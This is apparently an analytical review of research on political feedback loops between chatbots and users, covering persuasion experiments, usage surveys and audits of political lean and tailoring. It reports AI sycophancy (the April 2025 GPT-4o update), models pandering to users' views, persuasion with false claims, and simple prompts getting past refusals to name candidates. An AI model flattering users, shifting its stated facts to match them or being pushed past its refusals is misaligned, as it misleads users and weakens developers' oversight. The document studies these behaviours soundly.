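The spiral depends partly on whether people choose models by brand or by answers. If they choose by brand alone, changes in a model's answers don't affect who uses it, but each model still learns from a politically distinct audience.

The two-group equations from the previous section can show how far apart the models would move. If brand alone keeps the partisan gap at 19.9 points, with η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, two models that start at the centre would settle at about ±0.07, compared with ±0.26 in the full spiral. This separation has no threshold, because it doesn't depend on a small difference between the models growing.

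If people also react to the answers, with α = 2, their reaction is too weak to start a spiral. Without brands the models would return to the centre, but with brands they would settle at about ±0.16, and the partisan gap would rise to about 48 points. A model that Republicans chose for its reputation could therefore come to give answers that fit that reputation. The evidence on Grok thus supports limited fragmentation more than self-reinforcing fragmentation, at least until researchers know how strongly people react to answers alone.

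### How much people value agreement

Stronger evidence for the sceptics comes from a study of what people on both sides of an issue approve of. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers about 20 controversial issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some charged. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it.

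Five models gave their default answers. The team also had GPT-5.4 write an answer from each side's perspective, plus a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. On average, approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 percent between the two sides, and it was less than 10 percent lower than approval of one-sided answers that agreed with the reader. Default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, but Grok's did not.

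A developer could therefore keep users from both sides without disappointing either very much, which would weaken sorting. Stray and colleagues also asked people whether they would use the model again, and their answers closely followed their approval. When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, people's average interest in using them also rose.

Still, a small advantage in approval can affect choices if little else distinguishes the models. Suppose that agreeing with a reader raises approval by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that approval of each answer otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a direct comparison, about 59 percent of people would then prefer the answer that agrees with them to the balanced one. Stray and colleagues didn't observe such comparisons, since each participant saw only one answer per issue. Participants also gave lower approval to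 answers to charged questions, and people who care a lot about politics may ask more of them. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* mentions other research in which users preferred personalized chatbots that shared their political views, although these chatbots left them less informed.

This study also comes closest to testing moral fit. Party is only a rough guide to a person's moral views, because many Democrats and Republicans disagree with their own party on abortion or the death penalty. Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue, so their results don't depend on party. But they measured approval of single answers, not which model people would choose. It is still unclear whether someone would leave a chatbot over its moral outlook if its politics were acceptable.

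### Who uses which chatbot

Sorting looks weaker in the market as a whole than in the experiments, mainly because so many people use ChatGPT. The figures below come from a February 2026 survey of American adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) and *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026).

| Percentage who ever use it | All adults | Men | Women | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
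|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44 | 44 | 44 | 61 | 19 |
| Gemini | 24 | 29 | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| Copilot | 17 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Grok | 8 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude | 6 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The Next Web (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults in this survey use a chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT at least sometimes. If Democrats and Republicans were equally common among chatbot users, at most 56 percent of ChatGPT's users could belong to one party, even if everyone who avoided ChatGPT belonged to the other. Its audience could be more one-sided only if one party's supporters used it more heavily or rated its answers more often.

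Many people also use several chatbots. With Meta AI and Character.ai included, the average chatbot user has used about 2.4 of the seven in the survey. Only about 5 percent of adults use a chatbot but not ChatGPT, so at least three in eight Grok users must use ChatGPT too. There is little sign that people take their political questions to the chatbot that best suits their views, which would keep the models' audiences separate despite this overlap, as the section on the sceptics' view explained. According to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, 70 to 85 percent of people who asked chatbots about the parties or the midterm elections did so on ChatGPT. Evertune sells such data, and its figures don't show which party the users support.

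Political questions are also a small part of chatbot use. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that only a small share of American voters knowingly use chatbots for information about politics and elections, though ISD expects that share to grow. For now, these figures support the view that the loop is weak, at least for the largest model. Grok and Claude have far fewer users, so their audiences could still be quite one-sided.

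Even a clear party gap among a chatbot's users wouldn't show that they chose it for its politics. For example, *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans said they used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. Gender could similarly affect comparisons between chatbots, since men use Grok nearly three times as often as women do, but this effect is probably small. If 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women were Republicans, with the rest Democrats, Grok's mostly male audience would be only about 52 percent Republican.

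Claude's users are also mostly men, which would make them less likely to be Democrats, yet Democrats chose Claude more often in the experiment. Age might explain some of that preference, since 10 percent of adults under 30 use Claude, compared with 1 percent of those 65 or over. If people choose Claude because they are young, a change in its political answers won't attract many more Democrats, and the loop won't reinforce itself.

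### A blinded choice between models

The most direct test is still the one Törnberg and colleagues propose, a blinded choice between copies of a model that differ only in the audience whose feedback trained them. Participants could put their own questions to both copies, then choose one for a later session and say how far left or right each seemed.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Some participants should choose between copies trained on separate samples from the same mixed audience, to show how large a gap accidental differences in style can produce. Others should see a political description of each copy, sometimes accurate and sometimes reversed, and be debriefed afterwards. If people followed the description even when it was wrong, brand would matter more than answers, and we would expect the limited separation calculated above.

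The test would need about 750 people from each party if participants saw the copies as 0.05 apart on the political scale. By the simulation's equations, the sensitivity needed to start a spiral without loyalty would then produce a partisan gap of only about 7 points, which a sample of 750 per party would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

A cheaper first step would be to repeat the experiment in which everyone used both of He and colleagues' bots, but without the source lists and the coloured labels that marked each source as left or right. At the end, participants would choose which bot to keep. The differences between these bots are probably larger than those feedback would produce between two models. If Democrats and Republicans still chose alike, a spiral that depends on people noticing much smaller differences would look unlikely. A partisan gap in their choices would be harder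 to interpret, because people who notice a strong slant may still miss a weak one.

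## Whether conversations with models change people's views for long

If people choose a model for its politics, how much and for how long it changes their opinions depends on κ, the model's influence on them, and ω, their pull back to their independent views. Many experiments have measured immediate shifts in opinion, which are evidence about κ. But most used models that researchers had told to persuade, and models without that instruction seem to have much less influence.

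### Models told to persuade

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The participants had more than 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. The most advanced models of the time raised agreement by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group.

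The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, whereas giving them information about the person added less than one point. The team also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts from a small Llama model. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9. So κ depends on the model as well as on people, and a developer who wanted more influence could train for it. That would require data on how users' opinions changed, which thumbs-up ratings don't provide.

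*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was human.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
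| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and how strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how often it did.

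These effects are closer to an upper limit for κ than to a typical value. If someone starts at 50 and the model argues for 100, a shift of 12.5 points takes them a quarter of the way. But participants were paid to talk about politics, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner that argued for one side throughout, and few people would choose such a conversation. Choices between candidates may also be harder to change than opinions on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris.

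### Models with a hidden slant

A model can also favour one side while appearing only to inform. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed American political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without being told about any slant. In one of the two experiments, participants formed opinions on topics they didn't know. The slanted models influenced people's decisions, and UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that they often did so by reframing a topic.

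Using unfamiliar topics matters for both κ and ω. People with no opinion on a topic have little reason to resist, so κ is probably high. They also have no earlier view to return to, so the pull that ω describes may be weak until they hear about the topic from someone else.

Even a neutral request can produce slanted text. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues. They had 1,912 people read about two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the team had asked for a neutral, liberal or conservative version. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

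On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people's views on related issues averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the summaries requested without a slant, a difference of 2.5 percent of the scale's length. Summaries with a liberal slant moved readers of every political leaning to the left, while those with a conservative slant mainly moved conservatives further right. Karell suspects that the summaries would have had no effect if they had covered well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks.

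### Ordinary conversations

The most direct test of how ordinary use affects people's views compares the same models with and without an instruction to argue. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they selected the models that had given the most conservative and most liberal answers to survey questions. Participants talked with a model for three minutes and then said whether they supported the proposal. A control group answered without talking to a model.

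In the steered conversations, a hidden instruction told the model to argue its assigned side. In the unsteered ones, it told the same model only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The current version of the paper reports these effects:

| Comparison | Shift toward the model's side, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All conversations together | 3.5 |
| Unsteered conversations | −0.2 (no detectable effect) |
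| Steered compared with unsteered conversations | 10.6 |

The figure of 3.5 points averages a large effect and an effect of about zero, so it does not estimate what ordinary chatbots do. Based on the three numbers, steered conversations make up roughly a third of the average, and a different mix would have given a different result.

The unsteered result is informative because the experiment was large. In percentage points, its confidence interval is roughly −1.8 to 1.4, so any effect toward the model's side was probably small. This is compatible with the study of history summaries, which used unfamiliar topics and a finer scale. A question that allows only support or opposition misses changes too small to move someone from one to the other.

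But a null result here doesn't show that κ is close to zero, since the unsteered models may have given people little to react to. In another part of the study, Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 real users' political questions to five models. Three other language models classified 64 to 80 percent of each model's answers as neutral, though their classifications often differed. A model that picks a side when a survey forces it to choose may still discuss both sides in conversation. In that case, its influence could grow if training on partisan feedback made its ordinary answers more one-sided. Weak influence today is therefore better evidence against capture by current models than against a loop in which models first adapt to users and then influence them.

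People can also change their minds just as much without a chatbot, which is another reason to doubt the influence of ordinary use. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount. Both also moved toward progressive views to a similar degree. Without the search group, researchers could easily have attributed the chatbot users' political shift to the chatbot. For the loop, κ should count only the chatbot's influence beyond that of whatever it replaced, which was close to zero in this trial.

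In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be either persuasive or sycophantic. In the main analysis, neither instruction changed people's average belief in true and false statements, compared with the ordinary version. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large effects that Hackenburg's team found, because the trials measured different things. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side and the sycophantic version supported whatever each user already thought, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. The result is good evidence that these instructions didn't make the public less informed on average, but weaker evidence that they changed nobody's views.

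### Distrust of the other side's model

A model's influence also depends on which political party people think it favours. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

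| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Mild warning of opposing bias | 0.93 |
| Strong warning of opposing bias | 0.86 |

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent and the mild one by 23 percent. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34.4 percent without a warning to 22.1 percent with the strong one. People who saw the strong warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. A general warning about AI may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested one before conversations in which a model tried to change people's views and, according to its title, found a protective effect.

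People may therefore be most open to the models they already find congenial. If left-leaning users discount a right-leaning model's claims but accept a left-leaning model's claims, κ is higher for the model on their own side, and conversations with the other side's model do less to bring the groups' views closer. The warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, so a partisan reputation could strengthen sorting.

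The effect on where people end up may be modest, however, because few people use the other side's model once most have settled on their own side's. In the earlier example where α = 5 and the models settle at ±0.21, only about 11 percent of each group use the other side's model in a given round. If those people moved toward it 28 percent less, the models' combined pull toward the centre would weaken by only about a tenth.

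The experiment also tested only the effect of distrust. No participant read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so we don't know whether people trust a model that seems to favour their party more than one that seems neutral. Even after the strong warning, 72 percent of the persuasive effect remained.

Other evidence on this is mixed. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people believed a bot from the other side almost as much as one from their own. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their party, but the team had predicted no difference, and its pilot had suggested the opposite. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. For such people, κ would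 be negative for opposing models, but the finding is exploratory.

### How much of a shift remains

Two follow-ups give some idea of ω. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with human experts surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

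These two results don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 60 percent of a shift disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. Most of the effect seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts much longer, so a single value of ω describes the process badly. This comparison is uncertain because the two studies used different models and issues, and the true effect at the later follow-up could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

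The small lasting effect may matter more for the loop than the large immediate one. Suppose someone discusses the same issue once a month with a model that always argues for the same side. Each conversation moves them a quarter of the remaining distance to the model's position, and 40 percent of the first shift remains a month later. The table shows where they would stand one month after the twelfth conversation.

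| How the shifts fade | Share of the way to the model's position |
|---|---|
| Every shift fades by 60 percent each month | 14 percent, and no longer rising |
| 15 percent of each shift is permanent, and the rest fades faster | 40 percent, and still rising |

The first effect can't simply be multiplied by twelve, which would give a shift of 150 points on a 100-point scale, because people who have already moved have less distance left to go and part of each shift disappears before the next conversation. The table may still overstate the effect of repetition, because it assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, although by then the person has heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

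Ordinary use would have much less effect, even if part of that effect were permanent. If each conversation moved people only a tenth as far, the figure in the second row would be about 5 percent. Many people also rarely discuss politics with chatbots. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues, at most 13 percent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice before the 2024 election.

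### From one opinion to a person's values

People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. Suppose Ana reads evidence that rent caps reduce new building and decides to oppose them. She may care about tenants as much as before and have changed her mind only about what helps them. Since the models in these experiments persuaded mainly with factual claims, many of the shifts may be like Ana's. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to test whether people's opinions also changed on issues the conversation never mentioned.

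The position x in the equations summarizes a person's views on many issues, so when one opinion changes, x changes much less. If x is the average of 20 equally important issues, a 13-point shift on one of them changes x by only 0.65 points. A model would need to shift a person's views in the same direction on many issues to move x far. In the study mentioned earlier, moral judgements were still different two weeks after a short conversation, and these are closer to values than policy opinions are. But two weeks is too short to estimate ω, given how much of the effect on policy opinions disappears later.

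Actions don't always follow opinions either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support various causes, including by signing a real petition, and found sizable effects on what people did. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this research also showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. The best style for changing opinions may therefore not be the best for changing behaviour.

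In their own experiment on charitable giving, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, the team could no longer detect either effect.

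### Following people over months of use

Repeated use might make people more open to influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot. Over time they saw the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, whether or not it was personalized. If people are more easily persuaded by a chatbot they feel close to, κ would rise with use, and experiments with a single conversation would underestimate it. But the reported results don't include political opinions, and with use people may also learn when not to trust a chatbot.

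Records of real conversations can cover much longer periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they are more realistic than experiments but aren't designed to show what causes a change.

A long field trial could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use either a chatbot or a search engine for several months. The search engine group is essential because the British trials suggest that people who research politics change their views whichever tool they use.

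## Whether user feedback changes a model's values, and for whom

Even if chatbots barely influence people, sorting and adaptation could still make models' values diverge. That depends on whether feedback changes the values of the models people use, and whether a model then changes for everyone or learns to answer different users differently. Törnberg and colleagues shifted the values of small open models with synthetic feedback. The best-documented case of feedback changing a commercial model is a mistake at OpenAI.

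### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By that Sunday the company could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

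This update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the equations, the update probably both raised η and lowered λ. But OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a version that lacked only the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

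Users' reactions also affected the decision to release the new version. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may reduce flattery, but it wouldn't reassure someone who holds the capture view. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into unhealthy eating, was satisfied in the long term too.

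Neither explanation mentions a change in the model's political answers. A model that agrees more with everyone would support rent caps when talking to Ana and oppose them when talking to her landlord, so its average position might not move. The episode is therefore good evidence that feedback can help change a commercial model within a single update, but not that it pulls the model toward its audience's politics. OpenAI noticed the flattery in only two days, but a political drift of the size in the simulation, where the gap between models grows by 2 percent per round, would be much harder to spot.

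*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report that covers the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users complained about the colder tone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. So the company gave way to people who missed the warmer model, even after a public embarrassment over flattery. Those who complained may not have been typical, and their complaint was about personality rather than politics. But offering both models also let users choose the one they preferred without leaving OpenAI. If OpenAI had then trained each model only on ratings from that model's users, the two could have specialized.

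### What developers disclose about feedback

According to the *Journal* report that Low reproduces, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions that relied heavily on this method were hardly better at science or reasoning, but people liked them far more than expected. One person who worked on the model said it produced a "wow" bump in daily use. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

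After the April episode, OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In December 2025, with Google catching up, Altman told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The memo is direct evidence that competition can make a developer want to learn more from its users, but it doesn't show how much weight their feedback now gets.

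OpenAI has disclosed which kinds of feedback it uses but not how much weight it gives each, whereas Meta's researchers published the weights they used. To estimate η, an outsider would also need to know whose feedback a developer samples and whether it corrects for their politics. Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. But Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that they disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

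Heavy use of feedback wouldn't necessarily make rival models diverge. Most American chatbot users use ChatGPT at least sometimes, so its feedback probably comes from people of all political views. Altman's memo also set the goal of topping LM Arena, a public leaderboard. Tangermann explains in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that it ranks models by asking users to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. If several developers train toward this leaderboard, they all learn from the same voters, which works somewhat like pooling, although the voters may not represent the public.

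### Whether deployed models are separating

The results of two 2026 tests seem to conflict on whether leading models now differ politically. In June, the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions and checked whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
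| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. The models therefore differed mostly in how often they presented both sides, not in which side they took. Most of these percentages would fit a test of about 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok differed by a single answer.

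In the October test, according to IBTimes UK, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97 percent. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of races.

These results don't show that the models moved apart between June and October. The *Post* asked about issues and let a model present both sides, while Convovo asked about candidates and allowed only one answer. The model versions also differed, and Convovo used developer access. The ordinary apps refused its question, though Convovo's leader, Tapan Parikh, said that simple prompts could get around the refusal and largely reproduced the pattern.

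A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. Suppose a model's scores for each pair of candidates favour the Democrat by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between races. The model will pick the Democrat about 98 percent of the time, and it would do the same if both numbers were ten times as large. Convovo's percentages therefore show that each model favoured one party consistently, but not how far apart the models are.

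The same model can look different on two tests. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built to be conservative, leaned left in the *Post*'s test. But Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two multiple-choice political quizzes and found Arya the most conservative. Arya also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions when asked three times. Gab may have taught Arya to choose conservative options without changing how it discusses an issue at length, or Arya may have changed between the tests.

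To detect fragmentation, researchers have to repeat the same test on successive versions of each model. The Brookings team did something close to this by following the method of a 2024 study. The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, and only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Even so, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other quiz. The broader picture has changed little since January 2025, when Rozado combined four kinds of test in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* and found that most chatbots leaned left. So there is some evidence that Grok has moved away from the other models, but not that models are diverging in general.

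### What moved Grok, and what didn't move the others

The timing of Grok's change suggests its owner caused at least some of it. According to Brookings, in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that named low birth rates instead. A *New York Times* analysis found that Grok's answers shifted right on more than half of the questions tested between the May and July versions. Gradual learning from a Republican-leaning audience would not produce an overnight change that the owner had just announced.

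An owner may still choose a position because users want it. This choice could separate models in the same way adaptation does, although it isn't adaptation in the sense used here because no one trains the model on feedback. It could also separate them much faster, because the owner doesn't have to wait for ratings to accumulate.

Government pressure has had less visible effect. A Trump administration executive order against "woke AI" limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Brookings team found no sign that mainstream chatbots had become more conservative in response to the change in Washington, and most models still leaned left in the *Post*'s later test. Developers could also respond by making their models refuse more questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused quiz questions far more often than its predecessor, although the Brookings team doesn't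 know why.

Convovo's results suggest that the sources a model finds when it searches the web also affect which candidates it picks. Grok often cited conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers, while GPT relied more on Wikipedia and news organizations. GPT also looked up healthcare and abortion more often, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes and crime. When Parikh turned off web search for a sample of 30 races, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, but Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three.

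Parikh concludes that GPT's preference comes from its training and Grok's from its searches. That seems right for GPT, but three answers from Grok are too few to show which party it would favour without search. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* adds that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If these contained the developer's instructions about how to search or what to trust, the developer partly determined Grok's sources too.

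Conservative sources alone don't make a model conservative. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets, yet its answers placed it on the left in both Brookings quizzes. Its sources often had little to do with the question, so it may not have been able to use them. Developers also don't fully control what their models can find. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post about AI voting advice in Japan, explains that news organizations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while some campaign websites stay open. Models then treat campaign material as neutral information.

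Feedback from separate audiences explains these patterns less well. It could have reinforced Grok's shift, since Grok attracts more Republicans. But ChatGPT has a broad audience, so its users' politics can't easily explain why GPT picked Democrats almost every time. A developer could test whether user feedback changes a model's politics by training a release with and without it, then asking both versions the same political questions.

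### One shift for everyone, or a different answer for each user

If a model can tell its users apart, its developer doesn't have to move it toward their average view. As a hypothetical example that isn't from any of the studies, suppose half of users have views at −0.4 and half at 0.4, and training moves each answer 10 percent of the way from a neutral baseline of 0 toward the average view of the users the model can't tell apart. A model that can't distinguish the two groups stays at 0, while one that can moves to −0.04 for the first group and 0.04 for the second.

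| What the model can tell about a user | Gap between the average answers that left- and right-leaning users get |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but two models have opposite 60/40 audiences | 0.003 |
| The user's side, with 80% accuracy | 0.029 |
| The user's side, with certainty | 0.080 |

The gap in the last row is 25 times the gap in the first, although feedback has the same weight in both. A person's past conversations may be a strong clue to their politics, while their choice of model is only a weak one. The tailored model would still appear perfectly neutral on a standard test that includes no information about the user.

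Törnberg and colleagues tested whether training can produce such tailoring. They trained each of their three models on a balanced mix of Democratic and Republican preferences and labeled every example with the user's party. Then they asked the models 160 new questions with each party label. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 percent of the questions, and the differences were in the expected political direction. Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 percent, and those differences had almost no political direction. GPT-OSS was inconsistent.

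In the main experiment, Mistral had shown the smallest difference between partisan copies and Qwen the largest. This hints that a model that learns to tailor its answers shifts less as a whole, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models with one training run each. The labels also made the task easy, whereas real users seldom state their party.

Commercial models do change their answers when users announce their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 survey questions that divide the parties. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77 percent of the questions. This fell to 14–43 percent when the question began with "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93 percent when it began with "As a progressive Democrat". By the study's main measure, which compares how the answers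 are distributed, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest this asymmetry arises because the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. The models' own answers fit this idea. When asked which option the person wanted to hear, they named the Democratic one 75 percent of the time even without a label, and when asked who was probably asking, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. But Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such self-reports may not reflect what produces the answers.

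A fixed left-leaning baseline could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a model starts at −0.3 and moves halfway toward the user's position. It moves right by 0.35 for a user at 0.4 but left by only 0.05 for a user at −0.4, a ratio of seven to one. A fixed baseline would also explain why the models that leaned furthest left moved most for conservatives. So the experiment shows strong tailoring, but it doesn't establish how much of the measured lean comes from models tailoring their answers to an academic they imagine is asking.

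### Tailoring in ordinary conversations

Users more often reveal their politics through what they talk about. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers, in which simulated users let their views show through small talk, asked about one of five topics and pressed for a direct answer. On the harmless question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every model went along with the user. On abortion, they behaved very differently:

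- OpenAI's GPT answered everyone and agreed with each user's side.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
- Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, without adopting their views, and hardly anyone else.
- Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

The models that didn't tailor their answers on abortion all did so on pizza, so their restraint probably reflects developers' choices rather than a lack of ability. Five of the six models also kept the same positions on climate change and Nazism regardless of who asked. On abortion, GPT and Grok would both agree with a conservative, who would have little political reason to prefer either, while only GPT would agree with a liberal. Tailoring can therefore weaken the political sorting of users between models on one side and leave it intact on the other.

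Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives about abortion, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. A single bias score for each version would not have shown this change.

*AI Pandering* (2026) suggests that tailoring can be common even when users never state their ideology. In conversations with simulated users about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view 60 to 90 percent of the time. Their stated confidence in the same facts also varied with the user. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, though simulated users may reveal such views more clearly than real people do.

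The most realistic evidence comes from an audit that a Princeton team describes on the CITP Blog. It covered the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states with close Senate races, shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension submitted the same election questions to each account four times, twice with access to memories of earlier conversations and twice without. Two AI models rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers used memory.

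With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Answers to Democrats and Republicans were 0.19 standard deviations further apart, or about 0.16 points on the raters' scale. Memory moved 19 percent of answers toward the user's party by a point or more, and 14 percent away from it by at least as much. Memory seemed to change what the answers emphasized, since the slant of the cited sites and the tone toward each candidate hardly changed.

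This is far less tailoring than in the experiments with explicit labels, partly because the questions contained no information about the user's views. The result could also underestimate the tailoring, since ChatGPT may still receive a user's name and rough location with memory off. A change in emphasis isn't always flattery, since a useful answer about the candidates may well mention childcare first if the user has often asked about it.

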